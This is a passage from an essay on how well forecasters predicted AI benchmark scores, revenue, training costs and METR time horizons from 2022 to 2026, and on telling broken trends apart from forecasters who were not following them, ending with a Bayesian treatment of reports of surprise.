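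The contest's generalist forecasters were much too cautious about progress on the MATH dataset, but probably less so than most of the field. Steinhardt would have done worse than they did, since he had thought their numbers too high. He considers himself more optimistic about the speed of AI progress than the typical machine-learning researcher, and some of his students say he is much more so. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

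### The same questions a year later

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, and a year later he compared them with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). This is the cleanest comparison between generalists and people who follow the benchmarks, because both groups answered the same questions within about a month of each other.

By the end of June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was close to the middle of Steinhardt's range, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had given similar ranges on the same day as Steinhardt, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

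Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, so they had more information than Steinhardt. Their range for MATH was narrower than his and contained the answer, and he thinks they did better than he did on that question. On MMLU, the result fell far outside their range for the second year running. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote his forecasts, although he pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Progress on MMLU was about five times as fast as that median implied.

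Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress on MATH. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range, and progress was about 0.7 times as fast as the median implied.

Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, so he could check whether he was right for the right reasons. He mostly was, though he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data.

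The year before the exercise, he had judged researchers by their hallway conversations, and they seemed worse than the forecasters. When some of them made formal predictions with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the generalists. He acknowledges that researchers who choose to register forecasts may be better informed than those who don't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

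Most of the formal predictions came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

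| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result had a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made all four together about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did. The real gap is smaller because better language models were behind all four. The experts were closer on every question, but every result still surprised them.

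The experts may have done better partly because they read the news sooner. Google published Minerva, which scored 50% on MATH, around the time the tournament's first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They raised their forecasts a great deal in the final round but remained below the experts. Steinhardt ranked both groups behind Metaculus and himself, and ahead of Hypermind.

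Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own fields, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also came closer on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts better on climate technology and worse on AI.

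Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and the combined forecast of all participants didn't clearly beat it either. The institute says the algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well the algorithm did on the AI questions alone.

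Discussion could also move the better-informed group's forecasts in the wrong direction. Participants forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Ajeya's post, reports that the experts' estimates started far above the superforecasters' and fell after the discussion. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Ajeya thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

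### An expert panel on programming

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters, most of whom earned that title on questions about geopolitics, answer the same surveys.

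Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the 2030 forecast of 33% within weeks, by the time the institute wrote up the survey.

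The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When LEAP asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' 14% forecast amounts to about two problems. A model that solved 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of the 15 right about one time in 20. The record also goes to the best of many models, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The problems also change over time, and the institute accepts that later models may score lower on later sets.

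The size of this miss is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches the earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had also come close to the 80% time horizon that the panel expected for the end of that year. Forecasts varied within the panel, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best score on the programming problems to be at least 60% by 2030.

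### The AI Digest survey

Respondents to a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, were much closer to being trend trackers. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, beginning in late 2024, and asked them to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than researchers did in AI Impacts' surveys.

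Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's performance. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual speed ÷ expected speed | 80% ranges that contained the result |
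|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 | 58% |

(The speed ratio uses the log-odds scale for the percentages, the raw score for RE-Bench and the logarithm for revenue.)

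The benchmark ratios run from 0.7 to 1.9. In the Hypermind contest, the ratio for MMLU was 1.9 in one year and about 5 in the next, and the ratio for MATH was 3.9. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and years were different, but it fits the MMLU forecasts for 2023, where generalists did much worse than people who follow the field on the same question.

Over a third of the respondents gave 80% ranges for the benchmarks, and about 81% of those ranges contained the result. As a group, they were very well calibrated, but five benchmarks in one year are too few to establish that any one person is.

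The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because forecasts that were too low offset forecasts that were too high. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before this news was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. Forecasters who had seen the jump expected a little too much of the following year. They may also have misjudged their starting point, because the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests. The other results have similar flaws. For example, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from rather different tests.

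Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Revenue was the biggest miss in the table, and respondents were far too confident about it. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

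The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the AI Digest survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She underestimated revenue almost as much as the median respondent did.

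On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the new year. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a rate that would bring them to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of December. She thought recent progress might be faster than that long-run average, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, which she doubted METR could measure accurately.

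Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR's corrected estimate put its time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her January forecast much too low. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. A 100-hour horizon would be about 4.4 doublings from Opus 4.5, compared with the 2.3 implied by her January median, so progress would be about 1.9 times as fast as she had expected.

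The estimate for Opus 4.6 can't justify such a large revision on its own. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours by December implied a horizon of six or seven hours in early February, assuming steady growth. That was within METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra said that she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks, and only rough guesses of how long many of them took people.

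She gave more weight to what the model had done. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Elsewhere, AI agents had worked from very precise specifications to write a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), which would take a person weeks or months. She thought that after ten more months of progress at this pace, agents would be unlikely to fail half of all tasks that take a person 24 hours.

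Cotra's other reason is that longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully share a one-hour job such as finding a single fault in a program, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to split, and teams nearly always divide several years of work into pieces. If AI agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some of them could plan a large project and hand the pieces to others, and the project's length would no longer matter much. The time horizon might then rise sharply even if the agents' underlying ability were rising steadily. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole might take two months.

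METR's results since then haven't settled the matter. Its chart is reliable only up to 16 hours, and the newest models have passed that, so it can't show whether any of them has reached 24 hours, let alone 100. The longer tasks METR added in November 2026 may help, but changing the tasks can also move the estimates, as it did in January.

Cotra's other numerical forecast of AI capability from January has held up well. She expected the top ECI score to reach 169 by the end of 2026, and extending Epoch AI's June trend line at 14 points a year gives about 170. If she is also right about time horizons, they have left their old trend while ECI has stayed on its own. Her argument about dividing work offers one explanation, since dividing work would make hours of human labour an ever weaker measure of difficulty without affecting ECI in the same way.

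She had also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of the year, two in each of five fields. In each field, she gave one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she assessed how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

| Field | Task given 80% | Status | Task given 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after equal practice | Not done |
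| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as the best of its kind | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Arguably done |

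Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came evenly through the year. Three or four had happened by mid-August, depending on whether the mathematics paper milestone counts as met. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people told her that the systems couldn't yet explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided.

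The tally depends on her judgement and on two AI models that helped her with the scoring and sometimes disagreed with each other. She also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she notes tend to be easier for AI. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics.

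## Telling a broken trend from an observer who was not following it

A forecast can miss because the trend left its course, or because the forecaster never expected the trend to continue. Simple subtraction separates the two:

$$\text{result} - \text{forecast} = (\text{result} - \text{extrapolation}) + (\text{extrapolation} - \text{forecast})$$

The first bracket is the gap between the actual result and the extrapolation of the past trend, and the second is the gap between that extrapolation and what the observer expected. The extrapolation cancels out, so the equation holds whichever one we use, and the difficulty is choosing the right one.

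For quantities that grow exponentially, it is better to subtract logarithms, which turns the differences into ratios that multiply together. The generalist expected a time horizon of about 4 hours when the trend line gave 12. If the model reaches 12 hours, the result is three times his forecast, entirely because his forecast was below the line. If it reaches 50, the result is about 12 times his forecast, with a factor of roughly 4 because the result was above the line and a factor of 3 because his forecast was below it.

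The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the trend line predicts 24 hours, a cautious forecaster predicts 12, and the model reaches 12. The forecaster isn't surprised, although progress has fallen well behind its trend.

### The cost of training a model

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts both predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. The estimate relies on xAI's vague public statements, but if it is roughly right, the forecasts were already too low by a factor of at least 2.7, more than five years before the end of 2030.

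Whether the forecasters had ignored the trend depends on which trend one means. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which came out three months after the forecasters' last revisions, used data up to mid-2022. It found that training costs had grown about 3.1-fold a year across 124 notable systems, but only about 1.6-fold a year across the 25 that used unusually large amounts of computing power for their time. The most expensive system in the data was Google's Minerva, at an estimated $3.27 million. Extending the faster rate from Minerva to the end of 2030 gives about $48 billion. Extending the slower rate gives about $160 million, which is almost exactly what the forecasters predicted.

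Some of the forecasters had looked at the history. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes notes that teams wrote during the tournament. One team thought training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another calculated that an older, faster trend would have required a run costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. These forecasters believed the trend had already broken downwards. Others expected a shortage of training text, or wondered whether companies would soon stop "spending so much money".

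There were warning signs in the slower line, though. DeepMind's go-playing programs had been extraordinarily expensive for their time, and the cost record AlphaGo Zero set in 2017 stood for about four years. An outlier that early in the data makes later growth look slow. If both lines had continued, an average notable system would have cost about $500 million by the start of 2030, and an average large-scale one only $80 million. Epoch AI pointed out that the two lines couldn't both continue, but that didn't show which one would change.

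Grok 4 provides a result to test them against. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, which implies about $40 million for July 2025, a twelfth of Grok 4's estimated cost. The table splits that error in three ways, each starting from the $10 million that forecasters took as the current cost in October 2022. The middle row uses a later estimate from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 among models that ranked in the top ten for computing power when they came out.

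| Trend | Growth per year | Extrapolation to July 2025 | Result ÷ extrapolation | Extrapolation ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale systems, 2023 estimate | 1.6 times | $35 million | 14 | 0.9 |
| Top-ten systems, 2024 estimate | 2.4 times | $106 million | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| All notable systems, 2023 estimate | 3.1 times | $210 million | 2.3 | 5.3 |

In the top row the whole error is due to the trend, and in the bottom row most of it is due to the forecasters. The middle row is probably the fairest, but it uses an estimate nobody had in 2022, and that estimate doesn't fit neatly either. Extrapolating it back from Grok 4 gives about $46 million for October 2022, over four times the forecasters' starting figure of $10 million. Either the cost of the biggest runs jumped soon afterwards or the starting figure was too low.

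A better forecast was possible at the time. Epoch AI's 2023 report adjusted its figures for suspected biases in the cost estimates and for a likely slowdown in spending. Its best guess for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. So the superforecasters were partly to blame for their miss, whatever the right trend line was.

Ajeya Cotra erred in the other direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' 2024 figure with her projection of $1 billion for 2025, which she repeated in 2023. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The data cover only some models, but on these estimates she was too high by a factor of about two, while the superforecasters were too low by a factor of 12.

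The error mattered for longer-range forecasts. Hadshar put the tournament's figures into an Epoch AI model of when AI will transform the economy. The model's median date, originally 2036, became 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and 2052 with the experts', mostly because both groups expected spending to grow slowly.

### Why forecasters missed on Cybench

Forecasters' written reasons can help show where an error came from. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected a best score of 62% on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, but the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen of them gave and found two main causes of the miss. Some respondents hadn't extended the benchmark's past scores and argued instead that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

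An observer can be surprised because they ignored past scores or because they misjudged how willing companies were to publish. Plotting the past scores corrects the first mistake. An observer who made the second may still have been right about how good the models would be, and then their surprise is evidence about the companies' openness, not the speed of progress.

The explanations don't give an extrapolated value, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the trend. The error was 1.03 on the log-odds scale. If the earlier scores had pointed to 75%, the forecasters would account for 0.61 of it and the trend for 0.42. If those scores had pointed to 82%, the forecasters would account for all of it.

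In the same survey, people who did reason from past scores also missed. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high. Some had argued that scores rise quickly in the steep middle of an S-curve, and others that companies work hard to improve on this benchmark. Epoch AI's analyst thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the shortfall puzzling. It may have been chance, so a missed forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly from the trend.

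Revenue is closer to a real departure from a trend that people were following. Many respondents wrote that they were extending growth of two or three times a year. The AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold, so even an up-to-date starting figure would have left these forecasts well short. (Two-thirds of the explanations were too vague to show exactly which figures the person was extending.)

### Errors that repeat

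A single miss seldom shows whether the trend broke or the observer was not following it, but a series of misses can. Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year, and two people forecast it at the start of each year, knowing its current level. One expects last year's gain to repeat, and the other always expects 6 points. The table gives their errors (result minus forecast) if the yearly gain jumps once to 14 points and if it climbs through 8, 10, 12 and 14.

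| Yearly gain | Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 14 | Expects last year's gain | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps to 14 | Always expects 6 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Climbs steadily | Expects last year's gain | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Climbs steadily | Always expects 6 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 |

Both people are equally surprised in the first year after the jump. The one who refits the trend is accurate from then on, while the one who keeps the old trend is wrong by the same amount every year. His fourth surprise comes from the same break as his first, so it shouldn't count as evidence of another break.

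The steady climb is harder to interpret. The person who refits every year still predicts too low every year, because she updates the slope without allowing for it to keep rising. A quadratic would remove her errors, but it would mislead her if the acceleration stopped, so she may reasonably wait for several misses before switching. Her errors stay the same size while the inattentive person's grow, but a gap of 2 points is hard to see when the noise is 3 to 5 points either way.

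### Forecast errors and forecast revisions

Economists have a formal version of this test, which they developed for forecasts of quantities such as inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress a group's average forecast error on its latest revision:

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = c + \beta\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \varepsilon$$

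Here $x_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ periods ahead, $F_t$ is the group's average forecast made at time $t$, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If everyone already uses all available information, knowing how they revised their forecast doesn't help predict their error, and $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is positive, a group that has just raised its forecast usually hasn't raised it enough.

The size of $\beta$ has a meaning too. Suppose that in each period a share $\lambda$ of forecasters keep their old forecast, while the rest adopt the best forecast that the evidence allows, $E_t$. The average is then

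$$F_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda F_{t-1}$$

and rearranging it gives

$$E_t - F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

so $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A coefficient of 1 means that half the group fails to update each time, and a coefficient of 3 means that three-quarters do. The left-hand side is the observer's part of the error, with the best available forecast standing in for the extrapolation. The regression can therefore estimate how far behind a group is without anyone having to draw the trend line.

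Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of this lag among professional forecasters and others, in American and international data. Forecasters can lag even when they reason well. If each one sees only noisy information, it is sensible to move part of the way towards each new figure, and the average will trail behind in the same way. The essay *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time* quotes Coibion and Gorodnichenko's conclusion that the errors are "unlikely to be driven by departures from rationality". The economist Jeff Fuhrer found, in individual responses to surveys of professionals and consumers, that people revised their own forecasts too little when new information arrived, which is harder to reconcile with good reasoning.

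### What the AI records can show

The regression needs many cases in which the same group forecasts the same quantity at least twice before the result. Only a few such cases exist for AI, and they don't agree. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark between rounds and were still too low, as a positive $\beta$ predicts. The experts lowered their forecasts of training costs after discussion, and costs then rose above those forecasts. This is the opposite pattern and suggests that the experts deferred too much to the other side. A commenter on Ajeya's post about the tournament blamed "groupthink" among superforecasters.

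The direction of an observer's revisions can also be evidence that they were behind the trend. People who use all they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, the researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved earlier all three times, by two, twelve and five years. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. This is only weak evidence of lag, especially as different people answered each time.

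The benchmark forecasts look more like the table above. Steinhardt's forecasts were close once he had adjusted his expectations, while Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU two years in a row. Cotra was too high on training costs and most of the 2025 benchmarks but too low on revenue and time horizons. Errors in both directions are roughly what one would expect from someone who follows the trends and is sometimes unlucky.

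Two or three data points per person are weak evidence, however, and they aren't independent, as with the tournament's four AI questions. Measured progress also sped up in 2024, so someone who had followed the older trend perfectly would have repeatedly forecast too little progress, as would someone who had never looked at a chart.

### "I saw it coming"

Claims not to have been surprised also need checking, because people remember their expectations badly. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups beforehand that a particular outcome had happened, with a different outcome for each group. People rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than did people who had been told none. Most were unaware that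 knowing the outcome had affected their answers. Even when asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known.

With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff also tested people's memory of real forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students estimated the probabilities of possible results, and they later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

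Hindsight moves a remembered forecast towards the result, which makes the remembered error smaller than the real one. Someone's sincere recollection is therefore poor evidence that they were following a trend. A person who had expected a slowdown can come to believe that they had expected the trend to continue.

Someone with an accurate memory can still choose which measure to cite after seeing the results. Suppose there are ten independent measures, and each has a 20% chance of looking smooth even if progress has broken from its trend. The chance that at least one looks smooth after a break is then $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If nothing has broken, the chance that at least one of the ten falls outside its 90% prediction interval is still 65%. Real measures are correlated, so both figures are too high, but anyone who wants to claim after a release that the trend broke, or that it held, will often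 find a chart to support the claim.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, disagree about whether smooth trends predict the things that matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed an essay in which Christiano defends a version of the gradual view.

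Christiano expects any transformative AI to follow a slightly worse system that is already useful, so that the trend gives some warning. Yudkowsky objects that people usually identify the smooth trend after the event, and that it wouldn't have told them beforehand which abilities were coming. He said that people who believed Christiano's essay were the sort who got "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". (AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.)

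Forecasts on Metaculus provide a rough test, because the site's users have tended to agree with Christiano. Before the news about AlphaGo, their median probability that a program would beat a top go player in 2016 was around 30%. It rose to 90% after DeepMind announced a win over the European champion, Fan Hui. They then gave AlphaGo a 64% chance against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and AlphaGo won. Even measured against the initial 30%, the surprisal was only 1.7 bits. But DeepMind's chief executive had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, so the 30% may reflect that hint more than any trend.

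For GPT-3, Metaculus had no question that captured what people found impressive about it. The nearest one was about the best 2019 score on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts the next word. Forecasters expected more progress than there was, mostly because of how the question defined the result. GPT-3 doesn't look like a jump on that measure, and forecasters had expected models to become much larger. On protein folding, they had put the probability of a breakthrough by 2031 above 80% since early 2019, but it came in 2020, earlier than they expected.

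A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that the GPT-3 case supports him. If GPT-3 was on trend for predicting words, then the trend didn't help anyone predict what it would be able to do. The defender might also point to transport around 1900. Breeders had been making horses steadily faster, and a chart of their speeds would have been smooth and accurate but useless for predicting how people would travel in 1930. Early cars were so poor that an investor in horses had little reason to chart them. Such replacements are rare, but one can matter more than decades of smooth progress.

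Christiano replies that those poor early cars were the warning. New methods usually start out worse than old ones and improve faster, so anyone who charted both could see that the new one would overtake the old. He guesses that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He attributes the fast progress in go to how little anyone had invested in it before. He also asked Yudkowsky to predict whether neural networks would make a visible jump in a graph of chess programs' quality, which was a good request because it named the measure before either of them had checked it.

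The intercontinental missile was a leap in the trend of transatlantic speeds, but it was foreseeable from the trend in rocket speeds. Christiano is right that there was a useful trend to follow, and Yudkowsky is right that people had to know to follow that one. Neither has a general method for picking the right trend in advance, which seems to me the gradual view's weakest point as a guide to forecasting.

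They did record odds on one question. Christiano gave about 8% to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The result surprised both of them, and Christiano by at least one bit more. Someone who had considered their views equally plausible, and who took these odds as a fair test of them, should now favour Yudkowsky's by at least two to one.

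The odds may not be a fair test, though. Progress in competition mathematics could have been smooth but faster than Christiano realised. In that case he misjudged the trend, and his claim that progress is gradual would survive. Yudkowsky could fairly respond that a trend isn't much of a guide if its best-known defender can't read it four years ahead. People who did read trends well, such as Steinhardt in 2022 and the AI Digest's respondents in 2025, were forecasting about one year ahead, so their record doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint about longer forecasts.

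### Checks for any report of surprise, or of none

1. Look for a dated forecast on a named measure. Without one, nobody can tell how far the person was from the trend, whether they now report shock or calm.
2. Extend the measure using only the data available on that date, and divide the error between the trend and the person.
3. Repeat the division with another reasonable starting year or curve. If the answer changes as much as it did for training costs, leave the question open.
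4. Read the person's reasons, if they gave any. They may have ignored the past data, or forecast what companies would publish instead of what models could do.
5. Compare their earlier errors. Errors that disappear after refitting point to a single break, while errors that keep the same sign point to a stale trend or to continuing acceleration.
6. Find out whether they chose the measure before or after the result, and what result would have surprised them.

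## How far a report of astonishment should move you

Those checks help establish whether a person was following the trend, but not how far a report of their astonishment should change anyone else's mind. Bayes' rule can put a number on that if the evidence is the report rather than the feeling, since people sometimes exaggerate for an audience. The likelihoods must then describe how often a person like this reports astonishment after a break in the trend, and how often after an ordinary release.

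### A prior of 5%

I think 5% is a reasonable starting probability that a particular release breaks the trend, before anyone has reacted to it, though the history allows a range. Leaps worth a century of progress made up about 1.4% of the data points in AI Impacts' historical trends, and breaks worth a few months should be more common. On the ECI, thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and there is good evidence that one of them, the first reasoning model, broke the trend. That is a rate of 8%, which is too high because the count begins at the break. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 would add ordinary releases and lower the rate. If the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic turns out to be true of the whole field, it will count as a second break and raise the rate again.

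A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the odds after a report are the likelihood ratio divided by 19.

### Five reports

The likelihoods in this table are all assumptions. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Report | Assumed chance if the trend broke | Assumed chance if it held | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public is astonished | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
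| A researcher with no dated forecast is astonished | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 13% |
| A result beats a calibrated tracker's upper bound | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 39% |
| A result doesn't beat that tracker's upper bound | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 2% |
| A result beats an overconfident tracker's upper bound | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 10% |

The public's astonishment is weak evidence that a trend has broken because it is so common. The 0.6 assumes that most big releases will astonish many people even if they are on trend, as DeepSeek-R1 did. The 0.9, for releases that break the trend, is probably too high, since the public reacted only modestly to o1, which did break it.

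A researcher knows more, so the table assumes that only a quarter of ordinary releases astonish her. But suppose that in a fifth of the cases where she isn't astonished, she says she is, because calm posts get no attention. The chance that she reports astonishment then rises from 0.70 to 0.76 after a break and from 0.25 to 0.40 after an ordinary release. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.9, and the probability of a break falls to 9%.

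The 0.05 for the calibrated tracker is the best-supported number here, because when 90% ranges are accurate and miss equally often on each side, 5% of results fall above them. The 0.6 is a rougher estimate, set well below 1 because a real break can start without causing much surprise, as it did with o1-mini.

Even when a result beats her upper bound, the trend has probably held. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 would break the trend, and 30 of those would beat her upper bound. About 47 of the 950 ordinary releases would beat it too, so false alarms would outnumber real ones.

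An overconfident tracker's range is too narrow, so ordinary results often land above it. A false-alarm rate of 30% is plausible, since only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue in the AI Digest survey contained the result. But a narrow range is also easier to beat when the trend does break, so 0.6 is too low for his chance of being surprised after a break. If his forecasts are centred correctly and the noise follows a bell curve, that chance is about 0.9, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 and a 14% probability of a break. A listener who knows how narrow his ranges usually are can do better by widening the latest one and checking whether the result still beats it.

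### An astonished researcher is easy to find

These calculations assume that the listener chose whom to listen to before the release. Readers of the news usually hear from people a journalist or an algorithm chose afterwards, often because those people were astonished.

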